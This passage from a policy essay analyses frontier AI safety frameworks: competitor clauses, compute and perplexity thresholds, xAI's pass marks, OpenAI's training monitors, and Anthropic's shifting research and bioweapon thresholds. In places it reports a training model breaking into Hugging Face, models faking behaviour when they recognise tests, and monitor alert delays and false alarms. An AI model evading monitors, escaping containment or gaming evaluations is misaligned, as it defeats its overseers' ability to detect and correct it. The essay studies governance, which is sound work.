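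The company with the most capable model also cannot use this argument, because no equivalent model exists when that company releases its own. Every other company can then cite that model as the baseline.

### Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards

All three frameworks allow for competitors that take less care. OpenAI has the most explicit clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that danger. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, and then meet these conditions:

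- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

The last condition stops two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, because neither may go below the other. It still allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer with a comparable model. The first condition has the same weakness as the 10% example. OpenAI does not say what starting point it will use to measure an increase in risk, so a series of small reductions in safeguards could each pass.

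Google attaches fewer conditions. It reasons that if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also recommend less security if similar public models have weaker protection, or if it decides that the benefits of letting anyone download a model outweigh the risks. It does not promise to announce when it has relied on a competitor's weaker protections. Google also argues that its recommended security levels will have limited benefit to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

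Anthropic requires more disclosure. If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own model adds little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how this comparison affected the decision, what the benefits are and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

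Anthropic's promises about competitors mostly work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause, because it commits to more when others do more. The strongest ones apply to models that could replace all of its own researchers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model, if necessary, in two situations:

- It has a clear lead over every competitor. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes the lead is significant.
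- Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards. Anthropic must then match or exceed them.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to pausing in this one. Commercial pressure to release would probably also be greatest in this case.

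## Which parts of the decision can be automated?

A rule that takes effect automatically would give commercial pressure fewer chances to influence a decision. The decision involves setting a limit on risk, measuring whether a model has exceeded it, and acting on the result. How much human judgement the rule can replace depends on which of these tasks it takes over. Existing systems automate some of the measuring and a little of the acting, but people still set the limits at every known regulator and company.

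| System | Who chose the line? | What does it measure? | What happens when a model crosses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Legislators | Training compute, as the company calculates it | Stricter rules apply, unless the company persuades the Commission otherwise |
| California's compute threshold | Legislators | Training compute, as the company calculates it | The law's duties apply |
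| xAI's former pass marks | xAI | Share of bad answers on two tests | The model fails xAI's condition for release |
| OpenAI's activity monitor | OpenAI | Signals inside the model | An alert goes out |
| OpenAI's internet check | OpenAI | Whether a model in training has reached the internet | The training job stops |

In California, the measurement determines a model's legal classification, and people decide everything after that. OpenAI's internet check is the only one of the five that also acts on a model automatically.

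### How a compute limit works

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will. In the notification, the company can argue that a particular characteristic of its model makes it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter rules for models with systemic risk apply.

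The EU's rule is only partly automatic. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users. A company with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess that decision after six months.

California and New York set the threshold in their definitions of a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Its law, SB 53, has no procedure for showing that a model above the threshold is harmless, so its threshold is closer to a purely automatic rule than the EU's. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

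Companies can estimate training compute before they start, using a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction. It takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter afterwards. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is:

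6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

This model's training compute is just above the EU's threshold and 12% of California's. If it had 160 billion parameters and were trained on the same text, it would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations and avoid the EU's presumption, although nobody would expect it to be noticeably safer.

An inspector could check such a figure against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they take about 35 days to perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company that ran the chips for all 35 days but declared half as much compute would have to explain how it used them for the other two and a half weeks. The formula covers only the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so the company has to add the compute it uses for later stages.

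### Does compute still track ability?

The 10^26 threshold now misses some very capable models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took "considerably less", and the count includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the disclosure. A commenter there adds that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

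Better training methods are the main reason. The same commenter guesses that methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to train the same model to about a third. If that is right, a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations with the old methods needs about 10^26 with the new ones. More capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold each time researchers find a better method.

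Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the 10^26 FLOPs threshold on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

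David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. He puts leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's figures, published four days later, suggest that many leading models are much closer to the threshold. Legislators can address the reasonable worry about small companies separately by exempting those with low revenue, as California does for its framework requirement.

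### Would another number work better?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The measure is called perplexity. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

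Loss falls when a company finds a better training method, even without using more compute, so loss reflects progress that a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who calls loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

But companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Much of a model's ability now comes from that stage. Kaplan's data include three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) that had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to a wider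 gap between two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o at 127 and o3 at 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137. The two companies measure loss on different data, and Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions, so small differences mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine measurements of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI already does. It also wants independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes.

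Those measurements are closer to the danger but leave much more to interpretation. METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and reported that much of the confidential evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the interpretation.

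A numerical measure is harder to manipulate than a written argument, but a company can still do it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite. By Pachocki's measure this would be the worst model in the world, so no limit would restrict it. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist, and it might be unclear whether an unusual choice of training data is a trick. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the measure works only if companies act in good faith or competent auditors read the training code and data.

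Larsen and colleagues also worry that if companies may not train better models but may keep inventing better methods, the unused methods will pile up. Someone could steal them, or a company could use them all at once when the limit is lifted. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, mainly because it would provide more time and the industry could improve it later.

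### The case for keeping compute limits

Compute limits are a poor guide to which models are dangerous, but they are easy to apply because a company needs only a few figures that it already has. The company also knows before it buys the chips which laws will cover the model. Once the company and the regulator agree how to count compute, they have little left to dispute. An office with 36 evaluators can check a list of training runs far more easily than it can check whether each model could help a novice make a weapon.

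A model also can't influence its training compute (the number of operations used to train it), whereas it might answer differently in any behavioural test it recognises.

How much the errors matter depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. In the EU, the maker of a harmless model above 10^25 FLOP has to do some testing and paperwork, and can contest the classification. If crossing the same threshold triggered a ban, the error would keep a useful product off the market, and companies would have a strong reason to train dangerous models just below the limit. This fits the advice of Koessler and colleagues to use compute only as a first filter. Missing a dangerous model is the more worrying error for a filter, because nobody then examines that model more closely. Anthropic's disclosure is a good argument for a lower threshold or a second measurement, but a weak one for dropping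 compute.

### xAI's pass marks

A company can also attach a number to a model's behaviour. The clearest attempt was the safety framework that xAI (2025) published in December 2025, which set two conditions for releasing a model:

- it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry;
- it must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK.

xAI wrote the restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. MASK compares what a model answers to a neutral question with what it answers under pressure to lie.

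The condition on biology and chemistry measures how often the model refuses, not how much it could help someone cause harm. A model that answers 1 request in 25 passes, whether the answer is in a school textbook or is the step a terrorist could not work out alone. The framework named several tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, including one on practical laboratory work with viruses, but set no pass mark for any of them.

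The rate also does not show what a persistent user could get. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted questions, and each rewording has the same independent chance of success. A user who tries 20 wordings gets at least one answer about 56% of the time (1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 0.56). Real attempts are not independent, and someone building a weapon would need many answers, so the danger could be higher or lower than this suggests. xAI did not explain why it chose 1 in 20.

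The honesty condition was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which criticizes an earlier version with the same rule, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That seems a little too strong, because a model that lies easily under pressure is harder to supervise. But MASK does not test whether a model would copy itself to another server or sabotage its makers' work, and a model could be perfectly honest on MASK and still be good at hacking. The framework set no numerical limit for cyberattacks. xAI relied on the model's training to refuse criminal requests, because outside testers had found its models less skilled than a human professional.

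Even these rules were only partly automatic, because xAI chose the questions, could change its list of tests, and could answer restricted questions from vetted users.

xAI has since removed both numbers. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) refers to risk tiers, safety margins and "acceptable" risk, much like the EU's Code of Practice, but publishes no pass mark. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. The new method can take account of far more than two scores, and also covers cyberattacks and manipulation in more detail. But it gives outsiders nothing as definite to check as the December version, under which they could have tested a model on MASK to see whether xAI had broken its rule.

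### Monitors that raise alarms or stop training

Automatic action is most developed inside the companies, where software monitors models as they train and work. OpenAI described one such monitor in August 2026. It uses classifiers, small programs that check the model's internal activity for warning signs at every token, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitor adds about 20% to the compute needed.

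OpenAI now requires the monitor for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models. It was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what that model could do. The classifiers may have been able to catch the attack, but people had decided which models to monitor and wrongly left this one out.

By November, OpenAI also had a rule that applies without a human decision. It trains models in an environment with no internet connection, and the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds start only when the instruction arrives, so if an alert takes half an hour and an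 engineer needs ten minutes to understand it, halting the output quickly does little to shorten the total delay.

It makes sense to stop a job automatically for an internet connection but only raise an alert for "concerning activity". Whether a model has a connection is a yes-or-no question, and a forbidden connection almost never has an innocent explanation. Warning signs inside a model are much less certain. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless step in a million, a training run of 100 million steps would produce about 100 false alarms. Engineers can look into 100 alerts, but stopping the run 100 times for nothing would be very expensive, and staff would soon be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive or turn it off.

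These monitors also cover less than a safety framework does. They detect when something has gone wrong during a run, but people still have to weigh evidence to decide whether a run should start and whether the finished model is safe to sell, as OpenAI did when it judged Astra's cyber abilities Critical. People will also have to read and judge the safety documents OpenAI plans for training runs. OpenAI hopes these will eventually become full safety cases, though it admits that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

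### Can an AI system do the assessing?

Language models can read descriptions and rules, so they could in principle make some of the judgements that a simple number leaves out. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested this with the risk tiers of the EU AI Act. A language model received a short description of each AI system: the company's role, the field, the type of system, the data it takes in and its intended use. The model could search the Act's articles and had to label each system prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. The researchers were not surprised by the results for the explicitly regulated systems, because the Act spells out which practices and settings it covers.

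This is a fair test of whether a model can apply the Act to agreed facts, and a company could use such a tool for a first check of its products. But regulators often have to establish the facts, and the company that writes the description usually wants a particular result. If a description of a shopping centre's live facial recognition leaves out that the police asked for it, even a perfect classifier gives the wrong answer.

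Some of the categories also require a risk estimate. Systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses can avoid the high-risk tier if they pose no significant risk of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that this test requires assessing the concrete probability of significant harm to individuals. A language model can produce a probability as easily as a label, but nobody has a large record of past cases to check that probability against.

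Small omissions in an assistant's answer can also mislead users. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a test of eight AI assistants on questions about the Act. One question was whether the Act fully applies to high-risk systems that were already on the market before 2 August 2026. The judge marked down one answer that mentioned systems for public authorities but missed the large-scale IT systems listed in an annex. An owner of one of those systems who relied on that answer could have concluded that the Act did not apply to it. An assistant trained before July 2026 may also still give the old main deadline for high-risk systems, because legislators moved it that month.

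AI assessors are most clearly useful when there is too much material for people to review. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for about 50,000 people working for outside contractors, who had exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with its models. To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review the messages these people had sent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. At one minute per exchange, human reviewers would have needed about 1,100 working years.

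Without the model, there would have been almost no review in that case, so even an imperfect one was worth having. Its verdicts are weaker evidence for outsiders, because the company under suspicion also made the reviewing model. That model may also share blind spots with the models whose conversations it reads. It would be better for someone independent to choose the reviewing model, write its instructions and have experts check a random sample of its verdicts, including those on exchanges it judged harmless.

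In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favour a mixture of this kind. They want outside auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so that different auditors get consistent results and can keep monitoring a system as it changes. They would also have the experts' audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example because the company has changed the model. They think auditors should choose the criteria themselves instead of merely confirming the company's choice.

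### How automatic rules fail

A behavioural test works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. xAI's 2025 framework acknowledged that a model may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it can recognise a test. This is a particular problem for pass marks on honesty, because the least honest models are also the most likely to fake good behaviour. An automatic rule that only compares a score with a threshold will pass such a model if the score is high enough, whereas a human evaluator may notice that the result looks too good.

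Scores also lose their meaning when companies have a reason to improve them. A developer that must keep its answer rate below 1 in 20 can train the model to refuse the questions on the test, or questions that look like them. The rate falls, but the model may still answer other wordings of the same request as often as before. This can happen without cheating, because engineers naturally start with the failures they can see, which are the ones on the test. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming. Keeping the questions secret and frequently replacing them helps, but secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge whether the test is any good.

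Some tests stop being useful because models become too capable for them. Models have reached the maximum useful scores on Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once every new model passes such a test, an automatic rule tied to it blocks either every model or none, depending on how the rule was written. Other tests still distinguish between models but don't show where the danger starts. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model could stand in for its researchers, against 54.8% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The test does not show whether the dangerous level is 60%, 70% or 95%.

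An error in an automatic system can affect every case at once. The failure with Anthropic's contractors came from a single setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off the blocking of dangerous exchanges. It also switched off the logging, so no reviewer saw the exchanges that should have caused alarm. Fifty thousand human supervisors would have made many mistakes, but probably not all the same one, and some would have reported the problem. A second system that does not depend on the first would catch many errors like this. For example, a separate log could count how often the filters block something, and a sudden drop to zero would be easy to notice.

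People deciding whether a risk is acceptable get tired, give in to deadlines and find reasons to approve what their employer wants to sell. A fixed rule has none of these weaknesses when it is applied, so it is most valuable for decisions that someone will have to make quickly or under pressure. A rule that can stop a release carries different risks from a rule that can approve one. If a score can only block a release or trigger a closer look, a model that games the test is no closer to release than it would be without the rule, provided that people still examine the models that pass. If a good score is enough for approval, any weakness in the test can let an unsafe model through.

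### How much harm is tolerable?

No measurement can settle how much harm people should accept. Suppose tests and models of terrorism became so good that everyone agreed a new AI system would raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but would also speed up the development of several vaccines. A computer could calculate the expected deaths caused and prevented, but someone would still have to decide whether a death from an attack counts the same as a death from a disease, and whether the people who bear the risk have to be the ones who benefit.

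People also chose the thresholds in the rules that look the most technical. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let the government block a model only if it threatened harm above California's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. If forecasts of harm ever become reliable, a program could compare them with the threshold of 50, but it could not work out why the threshold should be 50 rather than 5 or 500.

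## How detailed should a definition of unacceptable risk be?

Definitions of unacceptable risk vary in *granularity*, which is how specifically they describe the risk. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, had a very general definition and would have banned models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. xAI's former pass mark was very specific and required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Definitions at both extremes cause problems.

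A general phrase such as "unreasonable risk" leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Two careful people could disagree about whether a model's risk is unreasonable, and neither could prove the other wrong. A detailed test settles more in advance, but it can miss the danger, as a compute threshold does when better training methods produce a more capable model with fewer operations. It can also go out of date, as Anthropic's tests of automated research did once the company's models reached the top scores. And a company can pass a test without reducing the risk, for example by training a model to refuse the particular questions on it.

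### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a specific legal test a rule and a general one a standard. "Do not drive faster than 100 km/h" is a rule, while "do not drive at an unsafe speed" is a standard. Louis Kaplow, an American legal scholar and economist, compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He argued that they differ mainly in when their content is set. Legislators set a rule's content before anyone acts, whereas a court sets much of a standard's content afterwards, when it decides a case.

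Rules cost more to write, because someone has to research the question and settle it for future cases. Standards cost more to use. Each court has to work out what the standard means for the case in front of it, and people who want to obey the law have to guess or pay for advice. A rule is therefore cheaper overall if enough similar cases arise:

number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

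Suppose a detailed test costs €2 million more to develop than a general phrase and saves €50,000 each time someone applies it. It pays for itself after 40 cases.

By this reasoning, Article 5 of the EU AI Act is worth spelling out in detail. Many employers may wonder whether their software illegally infers emotions, and one answer will serve a lot of them, which helps to justify the Commission's 135 pages of guidelines. The case for detail is weaker for the most capable models, because only a few companies train them and each new model may raise new questions. A detailed test may also go out of date before it has been used enough to justify the work of writing it. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that automates AI research three times between February and July 2026, and one version lasted only five weeks.

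Who interprets the definition also matters. A court normally has no stake in the outcome, but under a safety framework the company that wants to release the model interprets it, so vague wording gives the company room to favour itself. Kaplow also pointed out that rules can be complex. If a rule catches the wrong cases, its drafters can add conditions instead of replacing it with a standard. Anthropic has mostly done this with its threshold for automated research.

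### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Companies worry about AI that speeds up AI research because it could bring on every other danger faster than anyone can prepare. Researchers already use AI, so it is hard to define when its help becomes dangerous. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for this risk into a lower and a higher one. The table shows how the definition has changed since then.

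| Version | What crosses the threshold | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower | A model that fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that does a junior's whole job, even if research barely speeds up | A model that makes senior staff much faster but can't do a junior's whole job |
| March 2025, higher | A model that causes "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling (growth in computing power and efficiency combined) | A model that makes AI improve twice as fast | A model that replaces junior staff while a shortage of chips holds back progress |
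| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Much the same as the higher 2025 threshold | Much the same, with no lower threshold to catch the rest |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of progress that plausibly comes from automation | A full replacement for the research staff, even before progress doubles | Models that do most of the research and speed up progress by 80% |
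| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest extended pace seen without much AI help | A doubling by both measures | A doubling only of the pace Anthropic expected without AI |

The lower threshold of 2025 is hard to apply, even though Anthropic knows what entry-level researchers do. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A model might beat a junior researcher at nearly every separate task and still lose track of a project that lasts for weeks, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on how strictly one reads "fully". Anthropic did not want to rely on that judgement alone, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

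Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The rewrite had been under discussion for about a year, so the trouble with Opus 4.6 can't have been the only reason. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that crossing the lower threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic no longer promises to make that case. A new threshold for sabotage covers some of the same danger, but a model that can do a junior researcher's job no longer crosses any threshold for automated research.

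Readers soon noticed that version 3.0 was ambiguous, because fitting two years of progress into one could mean that AI improves twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies that it means the pace of AI progress. In its example of the difference, companies normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold increase. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

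Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive, so that methods improve twice as fast while the chip supply grows as before. The increase is then 3 × 9 = 27 times, or one and a half normal years of progress in one year. This model crosses the threshold on one reading of version 3.0 and falls well short on the other.

Version 3.1 compares progress with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. Nobody can observe that pace once researchers use AI every day, so the company has to estimate it, and a higher estimate makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, adds a comparison with the fastest progress the company has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Progress must now be double both figures to reach the threshold.

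If Anthropic expected a ninefold yearly increase without AI, and the fastest past period averaged twelvefold, the required increase would rise from 81-fold (9 × 9) to 144-fold (12 × 12). A hundredfold increase in a year would have met the requirement in June 2026 but not in August.

Anthropic also now requires that the doubling seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in version 3.1 it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. They may also prevent false alarms, since an estimate of progress without AI could easily be too low. But Anthropic has never said how much risk the threshold stands for, so outsiders can't tell whether it corrected an error or relaxed its limit.

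These conditions still leave much to judgement. A doubling counts even if Anthropic only expects it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models.

### The threshold for new biological weapons

Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 3.0 loosened this threshold by dropping nuclear and radiological weapons, and tightened it by no longer limiting it to states. A model crossed the new threshold if it could, for example, significantly help a team with expert support to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

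Anthropic revised this definition in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind. In version 3.4, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must now replace a leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

A model might help such a team design a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 without a leading specialist. That would cross the threshold in version 3.4 but not the one in version 3.0. A different model might save a team that already has its specialist a year of work on a far deadlier weapon. This looks like significant help under version 3.0, but it may stay below the current threshold because the model has not replaced anyone.

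The newer definition is better in at least one way, because it specifies what testers should look for, namely the parts of the work that only a leading specialist can do. The drawback is that a model can be dangerous in a way the definition does not cover.

### Do severe consequences make a company less honest?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0 of the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing the models. It seemed to require security against state-backed hackers once a model crossed the higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready in time without a pause in AI development, potentially lasting years, or a comparable slowdown.

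Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky also thought that a pause by one company would do the public little good, because competitors would carry on and the evidence of danger would be too weak to persuade governments. For example, Anthropic added safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. For these reasons, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, however.

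More detailed wording would not necessarily help. The pressure affects how people interpret a loose definition, but people who find an exact requirement unreasonable may try to meet "its letter rather than its spirit", as Karnofsky puts it.

Following a policy to the letter can also make an assessment worse. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and found several small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline because its staff were improving their methods. It had also replaced the test tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better. These are sensible reasons, and Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months. But a company can nearly always describe a departure from its own rules as an improvement, and in these cases Anthropic itself judged whether the departures were justified.

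Version 3.0 reduced the pressure by weakening the consequences, mainly by dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic now publishes reports that are supposed to describe the risk, whatever it is. Karnofsky expects people to write them more honestly when a bad result doesn't automatically stop the company.

A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post draws the opposite lesson. The critic argues that if the threat of a pause creates pressure to misrepresent the risk, people should doubt that Anthropic can govern itself, yet the company has responded by committing to less. The critic also expects the pressure to continue anyway, because safety and commercial success will conflict more as models become more powerful. Karnofsky replied that feeling pressure does not mean governance has failed. He said that people everywhere feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that he was describing psychological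 pressure, not pressure imposed by executives.

That reply defends the assessors' honesty better than it defends having them assess the model. A judge who owns shares in a company may be honest, but we still give a case involving that company to another judge. If the people assessing a model have too much to lose from one of the answers, someone else could assess it, and the consequences of crossing the threshold could stay the same.

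The two sides are closer than their argument suggests. Williams and Freund accept that the old policy created a perverse incentive, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to promises that a company will not keep. But they complain that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" because it requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. They suggest it could help create independent reviewers by committing to work with them. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which companies must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Karnofsky favours a system like US drug approval, in which a developer would have to make the case that its risks are low. The remaining dispute is largely about how strict a company should be with itself until such third parties exist.

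Anthropic's current rule on outside review has a weakness here. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, Anthropic must have one only if it has both concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research and left important information out of the public report. A company that would rather avoid review therefore has one more reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold.

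Anthropic did let an outsider check its work before it declared the threshold crossed. METR, a testing organisation, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. Outside review is supposed to reveal such disagreements, but METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret the evidence. Using independent judges removes the conflict of interest, but they can still disagree about whether a vague threshold has been crossed, so the wording matters whoever applies it.

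### Ten small risks can make a large one

Dividing a definition into more precise parts can also raise the total risk that it permits. Suppose a company lists ten separate dangers and accepts each one if its yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000. Its model passes every time, but only just. If the dangers are independent, the probability that at least one disaster happens in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10 ≈ 0.001

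That is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit the company applied to each danger. This is roughly the maximum, and the true figure may be lower if the dangers have a common cause. If the ten disasters could happen only through theft of the model, and would then all happen together, the probability would be about 1 in 10,000, though the damage would be far worse.

The total also depends on how finely the company divides its list. If it splits "biological weapons" into known and new weapons and keeps the limit of 1 in 10,000 for each, it roughly doubles the risk it will accept from biological weapons. Five companies that each accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, from independent causes, together impose a risk of about 1 in 200 a year. Over 20 years, one company's annual risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to about 2%.

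The remedy is to limit the total risk first and then divide it among the dangers. If all ten dangers together may not exceed 1 in 10,000, each gets 1 in 100,000 on average, and a company can allow more for a danger that is expensive to reduce if it takes the same amount from another. British nuclear regulators similarly limit one person's risk from accidents across a whole site, so an operator gains nothing by listing more kinds of accident.

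A company can't add up the risks from different dangers using capability thresholds alone. A model may be almost able to guide a novice through making a weapon and almost able to double the pace of research, but the thresholds provide no way to combine the two. Anthropic promises an overall assessment of risk in each risk report, as well as one for each danger. The overall assessment is the right place to address combined risk, but without numbers, readers have to trust that Anthropic added up the risks. Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the industry among the unsolved problems.

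### Should the limit be a number?

The adding-up problem is a good argument for numerical risk limits, because a company or regulator needs numbers to compare different dangers and calculate a total. Numbers also make it clearer what people mean. Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was "low", but one could have meant 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million without readers knowing.

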